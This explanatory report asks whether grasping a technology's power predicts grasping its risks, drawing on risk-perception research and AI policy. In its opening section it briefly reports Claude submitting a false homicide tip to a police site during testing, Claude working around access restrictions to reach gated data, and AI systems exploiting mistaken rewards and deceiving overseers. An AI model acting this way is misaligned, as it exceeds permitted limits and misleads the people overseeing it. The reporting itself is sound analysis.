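# Does understanding a technology's power predict understanding its risks?

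## What it means to understand a technology's power and its risks

Researchers who study risk perception ask how people judge the dangers of things like nuclear power, pesticides or air travel, and why their judgements differ. A natural guess is that people who understand how much a technology can do will also understand how it can go wrong. For example, a nuclear reactor that can power a city also holds enough radioactive material to force the city's evacuation, so someone who understands the reactor's power would seem to be partway to understanding its danger.

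For artificial intelligence (AI), it matters a good deal whether people who understand the technology's power also understand its risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, noted that world leaders had "woken up" to AI's potential within about a year, with billions of dollars in new government funding and nearly 20 national plans. If leaders who see this potential also come to see the danger of AI systems that pursue aims nobody gave them, then warning them separately matters less, and the people who worry about that danger can put their effort elsewhere, for instance into the engineering. Otherwise, somebody has to explain the danger to people who already believe they know the subject. People who work on AI risk were debating a version of this question by 2013, when they asked whether the world's elites would handle human-level AI well without special effort from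 anyone.

### Power, strategic value and benefit

The power of a technology is the size of the effects, good or bad, that it lets its holder bring about. Its strategic value is the advantage it gives a state or company over rivals. A technology can be enormously powerful and still give no rival an advantage if they all have it equally. Its perceived benefit is how useful a person judges it to be. Somebody who thinks hydrogen bombs have made the world worse may rate their benefit at zero without doubting that they can destroy cities.

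These differences matter most for decision makers, meaning people with the authority to start, fund, speed up, restrict or stop a technology. A minister who wants her country to lead in AI may picture better drones and a cheaper civil service. She understands AI's strategic value but may still have a quite modest estimate of its power. A national AI plan is therefore good evidence that leaders see strategic value in AI, but rather weak evidence that they understand how powerful it could be.

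### Three kinds of risk

Risk also divides into three kinds. Hostile-use risk is harm that an adversary or criminal intends. Accident risk is harm that nobody intends, including harm from failures while the technology is still in its owner's hands. Racing risk is harm that arises because rivals hurry and cut precautions.

The first two match what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call misuse, such as faking video for political disruption, and accidents, such as a self-driving car crashing because it misreads its surroundings. Racing risk is one part of what they call structural risk, where competition pushes even careful people into dangerous choices. They illustrate it with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers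 had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The death was an accident in which racing played a large part, so the kinds of risk can overlap. But a person can still see one kind and miss another, which is what matters for this report's question.

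One objection to the word "accident", raised in the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that much unintended harm would be negligent, and so would fall somewhere between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. This report follows his usage, in which an accident is unintended harm, whether or not someone was at fault.

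Alignment risk is the danger that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, up to the point where people lose control of it. It is a form of accident risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly classifies loss of control as a malfunction, one of its three categories of risk from general-purpose AI, alongside malicious use and systemic risks.

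In one small example from July 2026, the AI company Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's form to say that it might have information about a killing, though it had none. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the company's account, the instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. The police learned of the tip only in October, when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

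No enemy or criminal was involved. The developer was testing its own model, and the model did something that its makers had neither wanted nor thought to prohibit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, disclosed at the same time, that look less like a gap in the instructions. In some of them, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.

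Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and the tip was far less serious than the outcomes that alarm people. Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They report that some experts think this could plausibly lead to human extinction, while others expect that systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A leader who thinks of AI danger only as foreign hackers and enemy drones overlooks both incidents like the tip and catastrophic loss of control.

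### Going together, causing, and being enough

The claim that understanding a technology's power predicts understanding its risks can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that people who understand a technology's power tend to understand its risks too. A survey can test this, but an association could have several sources. Curious, well-read people may know more about both. Or worry about the risks may depend on belief in the power, since it is hard to fear losing control of AI without first believing that AI will be very capable. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found a hint of the association. Asked whether existing machine-learning methods can produce AI that beats the best human scientists, safety researchers averaged 3.57 on a five-point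 scale of agreement, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. Belief in the power and worry about the risk went together in this sample, but only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and the figures don't show which belief came first.

The second, causal claim is that teaching someone about a technology's power will improve their understanding of its risks. Testing it requires measuring that understanding before and after the teaching, ideally with random assignment. Field used a similar design to study a related question. He randomly assigned respondents one of four texts, including a passage on alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and measured their beliefs before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance. However, a short passage provides much less exposure to the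 subject than a head of government gets from two years of work on AI policy.

The sufficiency claim is that understanding a technology's power is enough by itself to understand its risks. Someone would have to believe this to skip the separate warning about risks. It is also the easiest of the three claims to refute, because it takes only one well-documented person who saw the power clearly and missed the risk. Such a person wouldn't refute the other two claims, just as the many tall people who can't play basketball don't disprove that height correlates with skill at it.

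If nearly everyone at the top of government and industry sees AI's strategic value, then recognizing it can't explain why only some of them worry about alignment. An association between the two across the whole public might therefore be very little help in understanding the few dozen people whose decisions matter most.

### A simple model of judged harm

Why would anyone expect the two kinds of understanding to come apart? Some arithmetic helps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on risk, gives as one meaning of the word the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of its severity. Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) describes this as the standard meaning in professional risk analysis. Write p for the probability a person assigns to a disaster, s for how bad it would be, and H for the expected harm:

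H = p × s

Now the person learns that the technology is more powerful than they had thought. The worst case gets worse, so s grows by some factor k. The lesson may also shift how likely they think the disaster is, which multiplies p by a factor m. The new expected harm is

(m × p) × (k × s) = (k × m) × H

and it exceeds the old one only if k × m is greater than 1.

Our initial guess assumes that m stays close to 1. But consider an official who puts the chance of a disaster at 2% and its severity at 100 deaths, so that her expected harm is 2 deaths. She then sees what the technology can do and raises the severity to 1,000 deaths. She also comes to admire the technology and the people who build it, and her probability drops to 0.1%. Her expected harm is now 1 death, so she is half as worried as before even though she believes the technology is ten times as powerful. Any probability below 0.2%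 would have left her less worried than at the start.

One psychological reason to expect drops like this is the affect heuristic, the habit of judging both risk and benefit from one overall feeling of liking or disliking. A drop can also be justified. For example, she may have learned about safeguards she hadn't known of. The model only records the change, so a falling H doesn't prove that she made a mistake.

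For alignment risk, m is plausibly above 1. In most technologies, greater power mainly raises s. A bigger dam, for example, can flood a bigger valley. But Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable AI systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviours that their training rewards by mistake. They add that greater ability could let a system pursue a wrong goal more effectively and deceive its overseers. If this is right, capability raises both the probability and the severity of harm, and someone who updates only s will underestimate how much the risk has grown.

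H also has to be calculated separately for each kind of risk. Suppose the official began with the same figures for hostile use, 2% and 100 deaths. After her briefing she thinks an attack is twice as likely and would be ten times as deadly, so H for hostile use rises from 2 to 40. H for accidents falls from 2 to 1, as before, and her total rises from 4 to 41. She would sound to a journalist like a convert to AI safety, even though she now worries less about accidents, including alignment failures.

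### How to score someone's understanding of a risk

All this assumes we can tell whether a person understands a risk. That is fairly easy where harms are common enough to count. Researchers can ask people how many die each year in car crashes or from smoking, and compare their answers with the records. Hansson calls this kind of probability objectivist, meaning a frequency or tendency in the world rather than a person's degree of belief.

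Nobody has observed how often people lose control of advanced AI, so estimates of the risk are degrees of belief. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists expert guesses ranging from 0% for Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. All five have thought about AI for many years. If an examiner graded leaders by how close they came to a "correct" figure, the examiner's choice of figure would determine who scored well.

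A fairer test is whether someone knows the arguments and the documented failures, including how a system might end up with the wrong goal although nobody sabotaged it. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Someone who can explain why this happened, and why it couldn't be foreseen from the agent's good training scores, understands something about alignment risk, whatever probability they put on disaster. LeCun, who has argued publicly about the matter for years, would pass this test, though a minister who quotes a 20% chance of doom because an adviser once mentioned it might well fail.

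Field's survey comes close to such a test. He asked the experts to rate how well they knew certain terms, among them "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. He found that 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard of it, compared with none for machine-learning algorithms. It seems people can know a great deal about building these systems but little about this part of how they might fail.

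The method is imperfect because people rated their own knowledge, and knowing a term is only shallow knowledge. Someone might also see the underlying danger without knowing the jargon. In the sample, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, far more than knew the term well. People who find an argument convincing also go on to read more about it, which will somewhat raise worried people's scores on a knowledge test. About one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, and those already interested in safety may have been more willing to do so. Even so, a well-informed sceptic can pass this test, which makes it much better than one that sceptics fail by definition.

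### Four questions for historical cases

No one gave the physicists of 1945 or the bankers of 2007 a questionnaire. For them there are letters, minutes, memoirs and decisions, and to compare cases as different as the atomic bomb and gene splicing one has to put the same questions to each:

1. Who grasped the technology's power, and when?
2. Which risks did they see: hostile use, racing, accidents?
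3. Did the same people see both the power and the risk, or did the two kinds of knowledge sit in different heads?
4. Did they act on what they saw?

The second question needs evidence from before the harm, because many people claim to have foreseen a disaster once it has happened. The third question matters because people in the same institution can understand different things. A ministry can employ one person who understands a weapon and another who understands how it might go off by mistake, but this does little good if they never share what they know.

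The fourth question is included because someone can see a risk without acting on it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, as well aware that AI systems carry significant accident risk. Work thought that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". He could answer the first three questions about as well as anyone, but his answer to the fourth depended on what those adversaries did.

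## Perceived benefit and perceived risk

Letters and minutes can show how a particular general or banker judged a technology. Since the 1970s, psychologists have used questionnaires to learn how the public connects a technology's usefulness with its dangers. They wanted to explain, among other things, why many people feel less safe with nuclear power than with cars, although cars kill far more people every year.

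*How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff et al., 1978) asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and smoking to pesticides and nuclear power. The method, in which people rate many hazards on many scales and researchers look for patterns in the ratings, became known as the psychometric paradigm. Other researchers have since applied it to avian flu, genetically modified food and, more recently, AI.

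### The rating task

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013, following the original wording as closely as they could. Some participants judged only benefits, such as jobs, money, enjoyment and health, and were told to ignore risks. They ranked the 30 items, gave the least beneficial a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as much benefit. Other participants scored the risk of dying in the same way, ignoring benefits. Everyone then said whether each item's present risk was acceptable and, if it was too high, how many times safer the item would have to become.

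Handguns had the highest average risk rating, at 77, followed by nuclear power at 64. Contraceptives, food colouring and food preservatives had the lowest, at 17 each. Electric power had the highest benefit rating, at 86, and smoking had the lowest, at 13.

Participants also rated every item on nine seven-point scales meant to help explain such scores. Five of the scales covered whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death would come at once or years later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, and whether skill or care can prevent the harm. The other four covered whether the risk is new, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it "on the level of a gut reaction", and how likely it is to be fatal if something goes wrong.

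Many of these ratings rise and fall together. Hazards that people see as catastrophic, for instance, usually score high on dread too. Factor analysis, a statistical technique that replaces such groups of scales with a few underlying dimensions, produced two, which Fischhoff and colleagues called dread risk and unknown risk. Hazards high in dread risk seem catastrophic and certain to kill, and people fear them instinctively. Hazards high in unknown risk are new, slow to show their effects, and poorly understood by scientists and by the people exposed. In later work, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), dread risk also included lack of control and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Fox-Glassman and Weber found much the same ordering of hazards as in the 1970s, and the same two dimensions behind it, but dread now had more influence.

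### Catastrophe and dread

In this scheme, a technology's power shows up mainly in its rating for catastrophic potential, because only something powerful can kill large numbers of people at once. *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits* (Gregory and Mendelsohn, 1993) examined the role of catastrophic potential using ratings that Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had collected from 175 people, who judged 90 hazards on 18 characteristics. The paper used regression, which estimates how much one characteristic matters while the others stay fixed. A hazard that was one standard deviation higher in catastrophic potential scored about 0.21 standard deviations higher on dread. The corresponding estimate for perceived risk was −0.10, which is too close to zero to distinguish from no effect.

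The pattern was reversed for expected deaths. Participants also estimated how many people each hazard would kill in an average year. These estimates strongly predicted perceived risk (0.37) but had almost no relation to dread (0.05). Smoking and drinking help explain the difference, because people rate both as very risky although they kill one person at a time.

Dread seems to follow the severity of the worst case, which is s in the earlier formula H = p × s, while perceived risk seems to follow the deaths that people expect in an ordinary year. Almost all the expected harm from losing control of AI lies in rare and extreme outcomes, so people could come to dread that loss of control and still rate AI as less risky than cigarettes. However, this is an extrapolation from averages over 84 hazards. Gregory and Mendelsohn found that catastrophic potential had a different effect for technologies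 than for consumer products and activities, so the pooled figure may describe reactors badly. They also left out terrorism and warfare, so their results apply much more to accidents and side effects than to hostile use.

Power has a different effect when people picture it as a benefit. In the same regressions, hazards that gave people more pleasure scored lower on dread (−0.38) and perceived risk (−0.19). Economic benefit had a similar but somewhat weaker association with both (−0.28 and −0.14). A reactor's power will probably make it more frightening to someone who pictures a ruined town and less frightening to someone who pictures cheap electricity.

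### The inverse relation

Researchers call this negative link between benefit and risk the inverse risk-benefit relation. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found that it held under two measures and was associated with people's overall evaluation of the technology. People tended to call activities they liked useful and safe, and activities they disliked useless and dangerous. People with strong feelings either way had the widest gap between their benefit and risk ratings. Alhakami and Slovic concluded that people confound risk and benefit in their minds.

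This is a mistake only if risk and benefit are related differently in the world than in people's minds. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) argue in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that the true correlation should be positive, because society tends to forbid things that are dangerous and useless, so the dangerous things that remain should mostly be useful. This is plausible for medicines and power stations, which need a licence, but less so for cigarettes.

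The strength of the inverse relation also depends a good deal on which hazards researchers include. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, analysed 575 young Swedes' ratings of 64 activities on seven-point scales. One group rated only risk, another only benefit, and a third rated both. The correlation between average risk and average benefit was −0.85 in the group that rated both, and −0.86 when the averages came from separate groups. So the pattern doesn't come from people adjusting one answer to fit the other. But the list ran from cocaine, ecstasy and shoplifting to reading and drinking water, and people can conclude that reading is both safer and more worthwhile than cocaine without using a mental shortcut.

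The 30 items from 1978 are more mixed. They include surgery, police work and fire fighting, which are both valuable and dangerous, and food colouring and spray cans, which are neither. Fischhoff and colleagues reported an inverse relation for many of these items. However, the averages that Fox-Glassman and Weber published give a correlation between benefit and risk of about 0.06, which is close to zero. Participants in the 1970s rated nuclear power very low in benefit, but by 2013 it ranked ninth of the 30 for benefit while remaining second for risk. Different people rated benefit and risk, so these rankings show that a technology can have a reputation for being both useful and dangerous, but not that any individual held both views.

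### Hurrying people

Finucane and colleagues proposed the affect heuristic to explain the inverse relation. They argued that people attach positive and negative feelings to their mental images of a technology, and that consulting these feelings is quicker than listing pros and cons. If people rely on feeling because it is quick, hurrying them should strengthen the inverse relation.

Their first experiment tested this on 54 first-year psychology students at the University of Western Australia, who rated 23 items for risk and benefit to Australian society. For 28 of the students, a clock on the screen ran out after 5.2 seconds on each item, and the computer then beeped until they answered. The other 26 could take as long as they liked.

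Across the 23 items, average risk and average benefit correlated at −0.75 without time pressure and −0.80 with it. Excluding the two extreme items, cigarettes and solar power, weakened the correlations to −0.62 and −0.69. When Finucane and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each student, the average was −0.33 without time pressure and −0.45 with it. That difference was borderline (p = 0.05, on a test that counts only differences in the predicted direction), so the effect of time pressure on this measure could easily be chance.

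### Comparing hazards and comparing people

All these correlations compare hazards. They show that people generally see the things they consider useful as safe. To find out whether someone who sees more benefit in a technology also sees more risk in it, or less, we have to compare different people's judgments of the same technology.

The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose Anna rates cigarettes 1 for benefit and 5 for risk, and solar power 5 for benefit and 1 for risk. Ben rates everything one point higher, giving cigarettes 2 and 6 and solar power 6 and 2. Both rate solar power higher in benefit and lower in risk than cigarettes, so benefit and risk are inversely related across the two hazards. But Ben sees more benefit and more risk than Anna in each hazard, so the relation across the two people is positive.

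In Finucane and colleagues' first experiment, the correlation between perceived benefit and perceived risk across students in the group without time pressure averaged only −0.12 over the 23 items. It was clearly negative for just two items, mobile phones (−0.44) and cars (−0.36). It was −0.07 for both nuclear power and pesticides, and +0.21 for air travel. With a correlation of −0.12, the two ratings share about 1.4% of their variation, so a student's rating of how useful a technology was barely predicted the same student's rating of how dangerous it was.

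Time pressure had a clearer effect here. The average correlation became −0.37, and the correlations were significantly negative for 13 of the 23 items, though not for nuclear power (−0.30). This supports the affect heuristic better than the borderline difference between individual students does. However, a minister may be busy but has more than five seconds to decide how risky nuclear power is. The condition without time pressure, in which the relation was weak, seems closer to her situation.

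The correlation between individuals' ratings may be somewhat stronger than it looks. Averaging over 26 students reduces the effect of careless clicks and odd readings of the question, but a comparison of individuals uses single ratings, which are noisier. If half of the variation in each set of ratings were noise, a true correlation of −0.24 would appear as −0.12. Even at −0.24, plenty of people would think a technology both very useful and very dangerous.

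### Texts that address only one side

Finucane and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether learning about a technology's benefits changes people's views of its risks, which a correlation can't show. They asked 219 students at the University of Oregon to rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives for benefit and risk to American society, on ten-point scales. The students then read a short text about each technology and rated all three again. The texts presented the technology as having high benefit, low benefit, high risk or low risk, and each student got the same version for all three technologies.

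The low-risk text on nuclear power, for example, described a good safety record, federal regulators at every plant, and an accident at Three Mile Island that harmed nobody's health. It did not mention benefits. After students read it, their average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

With four versions and three technologies, there were 12 such comparisons. The more a text raised the rating it dealt with, the more the other rating tended to fall, with a correlation of −0.75 across the 12. The first experiment produced the same number by coincidence. Individual students were much less predictable. The text moved its target rating in the intended direction in only 331 of 657 readings. In those 331, the other rating moved in the opposite direction to the target rating, as predicted, in 45%, stayed the same in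 31%, and moved in the same direction in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated this experiment in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), using the same texts and a much larger sample of 1,552 people, half from the United States and half from the United Kingdom. They preregistered their plans and used a statistical model that accounts for each person rating three technologies. Their results, averaged over the technologies, show how each version of the text changed the rating it did not address.

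| Version of the text | Rating it did not address | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |
| High risk | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |

Three of the four predictions held. Praising a technology's benefits lowered its perceived risk by 0.62 points on a ten-point scale. This result matters most for leaders who hear a great deal about what a technology can do for them. Playing down the benefits did not raise perceived risk as predicted. If anything, risk ratings fell slightly. The praise may therefore not explain the whole 0.62-point drop, since readers' risk ratings might fall a little after any text that leaves risks out. The gap between the high-benefit and low-benefit groups was a modest 0.48 points. Participants made their second ratings straight after reading, so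 the experiment can't show how long the effect lasts.

### Feeling, or something else

Efendic and colleagues consider their results consistent with the affect heuristic, but note that neither their experiment nor the original shows that feeling caused the results. Nobody measured how participants felt about nuclear power between reading the text and giving the second ratings. The inverse relation was somewhat stronger among American participants who reported a better general mood, but general mood does not measure how someone feels about a particular technology, such as natural gas.

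One rival explanation is that when people are asked how risky something is, they report its harms minus its benefits. Gregory and Mendelsohn drew this conclusion from regressions in which more beneficial hazards got lower risk ratings even with expected deaths held fixed. It would also explain why the same inverse pattern appeared in Sweden when separate groups rated risk and benefit, since people who rate only risk can still subtract the benefits.

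Finucane and colleagues designed their experiments partly to rule out the possibility that people subtract benefits from risks when they rate risk. They reasoned that subtracting takes thought, so people should do it less when hurried, but the inverse relation between perceived benefit and perceived risk grew stronger under time pressure. This argument has some force, but people can also judge very quickly whether something is roughly worth it. The second experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because a reader who learns that the benefits are larger will lower her risk rating whether she subtracts or goes by feeling.

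If people do make net judgements, the results mean something different. An official who calls AI "low risk" after a briefing on its economic promise may still remember all the dangers and mean that they are worth accepting. Her estimate of the probability of an accident, p in the earlier formula, could be the same as before the briefing.

Ease of recall is another possible explanation. People who have just read about the advantages of nuclear power may think of accidents less readily when asked about its risks. In separate work, Efendic found that changing what people recalled shifted their judgements of risk more than changing how they felt. Some participants may also take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good, in which case both ratings partly measure the same overall opinion.

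Playing down a technology's benefits did not make it seem riskier, which is a problem for both the affect heuristic and the net-judgement account, since both predict that it would. Efendic and colleagues suggest that a dull text about limited usefulness may not stir much feeling. They also suggest that participants may know that useless technologies are seldom allowed to be very dangerous.

### Thinking style

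If the inverse relation comes from relying on quick feelings, it should be weaker in people who think carefully. Two Swedish studies tested this and got opposite results.

Skagerlund and colleagues gave 41 university students the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer, and asked them to rate the risks and benefits of the 64 activities. Students who did better on the puzzles had a weaker inverse relation between their risk and benefit ratings. The correlation between test score and the weakness of this relation was 0.44. It fell to 0.32 after the researchers controlled for general intelligence, which is only just distinguishable from zero with 41 students.

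Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021), in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, surveyed 3,228 Swedes about pesticides, food additives, vaccination, and gene technology for plant breeding and for stem cells. They also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Among the 635 people with a high need for cognition, those who saw more benefit to humans saw less harm, with correlations from −0.39 for pesticides to −0.60 for vaccination. Among the 500 people with the lowest need for cognition, the correlations were positive for all five technologies, from 0.34 to 0.44. Sleboda and Lagerkvist had expected the inverse relation to be weaker among people with a high need for cognition.

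The positive correlations may partly reflect how people fill in surveys. The low group's average ratings for both benefit and harm were just above the middle of the eleven-point scale, as you would expect if some of them gave similar answers to every question, like Ben in the example above. The thinking scale would tend to put such people in the low group. Twelve of its 30 statements express a liking for thought, and the other 18 express a dislike and are scored in reverse. Someone who ticked 4 out of 5 for every statement would score 12 × 4 + 18 × 2 = 84, below the cut-off of about 87.5.

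The negative correlations among keen thinkers are harder to dismiss. Sleboda and Lagerkvist suggest motivated reasoning, in which people use their intelligence to defend views they already hold. They cite Dan Kahan and colleagues, who found that people with better numerical skills were more divided over climate change and nuclear power. Knowledge could also contribute. Keen thinkers on average rated vaccination 8.7 for benefit and 4.4 for harm, and someone who has read the medical evidence has good reason to rate it that way. But keen thinkers with a neutral attitude to a technology still tended to give its harms and benefits very different ratings, which fits poorly with the idea that strong feelings alone explain the correlations.

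The two studies may not contradict each other. Solving trick puzzles is different from enjoying thinking, and Skagerlund and colleagues compared activities within each student's answers, whereas Sleboda and Lagerkvist compared people judging the same technology. Sleboda and Lagerkvist's comparison bears more directly on what leaders believe, and its sample is far larger. Ministers and chief executives presumably enjoy thinking more than most people do. If they resemble the keen thinkers in Sweden, those most impressed by a technology's benefits would tend to worry less about its risks. Studies disagree on whether technical expertise removes this inverse relation.

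### Benefit without power

The experiments that used texts varied how beneficial a technology sounded, not how powerful it sounded. The low-benefit text on nuclear power said that it supplied only a small part of America's electricity and that solar, wind and geothermal energy could replace it. A reader could accept all of that and still believe that a reactor can contaminate a whole region.

The high-benefit text comes closer to describing power and strategic value, since it presented nuclear power as a source of almost unlimited electricity that would free the country from imported oil. But it presented these as good things, so it is unclear whether perceived risk fell because the technology seemed more powerful, because it seemed to strengthen the nation, or because it seemed more appealing. The published averages also combine nuclear power with natural gas and food preservatives, and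 few people think of preservatives as powerful.

A direct test would keep the tone of the description the same and change only the system's capability. Some participants might read about an AI system that does the work of one competent chemist, and others about one that does the work of ten thousand, without being told whether the chemistry is for medicines or poisons. Another version could vary strategic value by telling some participants that the first country to own the system would keep its lead for decades, and others that every country would get it in the same year. If people see more risk in technologies they consider more powerful, those who read about the more capable system should rate its risk higher.

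Such a test would also need more than one question about risk. Finucane and colleagues and Efendic and colleagues asked for a single number, and their high-risk text on nuclear power mentioned reactor accidents, waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years, and plutonium that could be used in weapons. Readers worried about bombs and readers worried about meltdowns would both have given a higher number. With separate questions about attack, racing and accident, researchers could see whether a story about national advantage makes people more afraid of a rival's system and less afraid of their own.

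## Whether experts judge risks differently from lay people, or better

The people in those experiments were mostly students and members of the public. A toxicologist or a nuclear engineer knows far more about what a technology can do. If understanding a technology's power leads to understanding its risks, specialists should judge those risks more accurately than lay people. For years researchers generally accepted that specialists did, largely because of one comparison that involved 15 experts.

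### Fifteen experts and thirty hazards

Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein published that comparison in 1985. They asked members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a club for business and professional people, and the 15 experts to rate the risk of dying across American society from each of 30 hazards, including nuclear power, surgery and spray cans. Everyone used the same proportional scale as in the 1978 study.

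Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, report the correlation between these scores and the number of people each hazard killed in a year. It was 0.92 for the experts, 0.62 for the League, 0.56 for the club and 0.50 for the students. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in scores that annual deaths accounted for, which was about 85% for the experts but only 25% to 38% for the lay groups.

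Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein concluded that most experts take "risk" to mean something like yearly deaths, while lay people also consider other things. But when asked directly about qualities such as control, severity and whether people take on the risk voluntarily, experts and lay people gave similar answers. The experts could see what was frightening about nuclear power but seem to have left it out of their risk scores.

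That makes 0.92 against 0.56 a poor measure of who knows more. Someone who scores nuclear power high because it could ruin a region may still be right about how many people it kills each year. Also, nobody had made clear to the lay groups that death rates were the standard.

In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found that lay people overestimated how often rare causes of death occur and underestimated common ones. They also overestimated well-publicized causes, such as homicide and tornadoes, and underestimated less publicized ones, such as diabetes and asthma.

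It is also unclear what the 15 were expert in. Wright and colleagues doubt that anyone could have had specialist knowledge of mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. The experts may simply have known the mortality statistics, which doesn't require knowing how a reactor works.

### Nine studies

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with the public. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately.

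The second conclusion is easy to explain, because only one of the nine studies, the one with 15 experts, compared risk judgements with a record of actual harm. The first is more surprising, because most of the studies did report differences. Toxicologists, nuclear scientists and computer scientists generally saw less risk in their own fields than the public did. The 15 experts were an exception, rating 26 of the 30 hazards as riskier than each lay group did. Rowe and Wright object that the experts also differed from the public in sex, age and education, all of which are associated with different judgements of risk.

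Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004), in *Aviation Risk Perception*, cite a Dutch study of the millennium bug, the date fault that people feared would disable computers on 1 January 2000, whose experts and lay people differed in sex, age and education. Men made up 93% of the experts and 63% of the lay sample. The experts were on average ten years younger, and 88% of them were highly educated, compared with 41% of the lay people.

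Suppose that men rated the bug's risk at 3 and women at 4, whatever they knew about computers. The experts would then average 3.07 and the lay people 3.37, and the difference could be mistaken for an effect of expertise. But in this example a one-point difference between the sexes produces a gap of only 0.3 between the groups, so sex alone could explain only a fairly small difference between experts and lay people. Education might explain more, since the groups differed more in education than in sex. Matching the groups has a drawback, as Thomson and colleagues point out, because computer experts are typically young, educated men.

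Rowe and Wright's conclusion is about the quality of the evidence. Nine flawed comparisons can't establish whether expertise changes how people judge risk.

### Underwriters and students

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements of risk*, tried to give experts a fairer chance to show what they knew. They compared life underwriters, who assess applicants for life insurance, with university students. They asked both groups how likely people are to die of a given condition, and how likely someone who has the condition is to die of it, rather than asking about "risk". The chief underwriter said that the second question captured the core of his daily work. Participants also judged which of two conditions was deadlier, and by how many times.

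Both groups put the conditions in roughly the right order but overestimated the chance of dying from nearly all of them, and the students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. When comparing pairs of conditions, the underwriters were significantly more accurate about how many times deadlier one was than the other, although both groups underestimated the ratios. The underwriters also picked the deadlier condition more often, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

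Underwriters barely beat students at estimating deaths, although their job is to price the risk of death. Students are probably better informed than the average adult, which may have narrowed the gap a little. But Wright and colleagues mainly attribute the result to how underwriters learn. Trainers assess junior underwriters by how closely they agree with their seniors. The true test of a judgement is whether the customer dies early, but that death may come 20 years into a 25-year policy, when nobody will connect it with the original decision.

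### When experience improves judgement

Weather forecasters learn much faster. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when she predicts a 70% chance of rain. American forecasters are very well calibrated, and a 1985 evaluation found that they predicted some kinds of weather more accurately than the statistical methods then available. Researchers have also found good calibration in horse betting, bridge and interest rate forecasts, but poor calibration among clinical psychologists and judges of maize.

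Bolger and Wright explained this mixture in a 1994 review, which counted six studies of good expert performance and nine of poor. They argued that experts perform well only when the task resembles what they do at work and is learnable, meaning that the experts have good data or get usable feedback on their judgements. They expected experts to do badly if either condition fails, and no better than novices if both fail.

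People also have to pay attention to feedback to learn from it. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week but are no better than other people at judging how often certain hands come up, apparently because nothing in the job gives them a reason to care. Feedback can also mislead when a judgement affects its own outcome. A waiter who expects a bad tip may serve the table badly and get one as a result. Similarly, a safety official who shuts a plant because she thinks it dangerous will never find out whether it would have failed.

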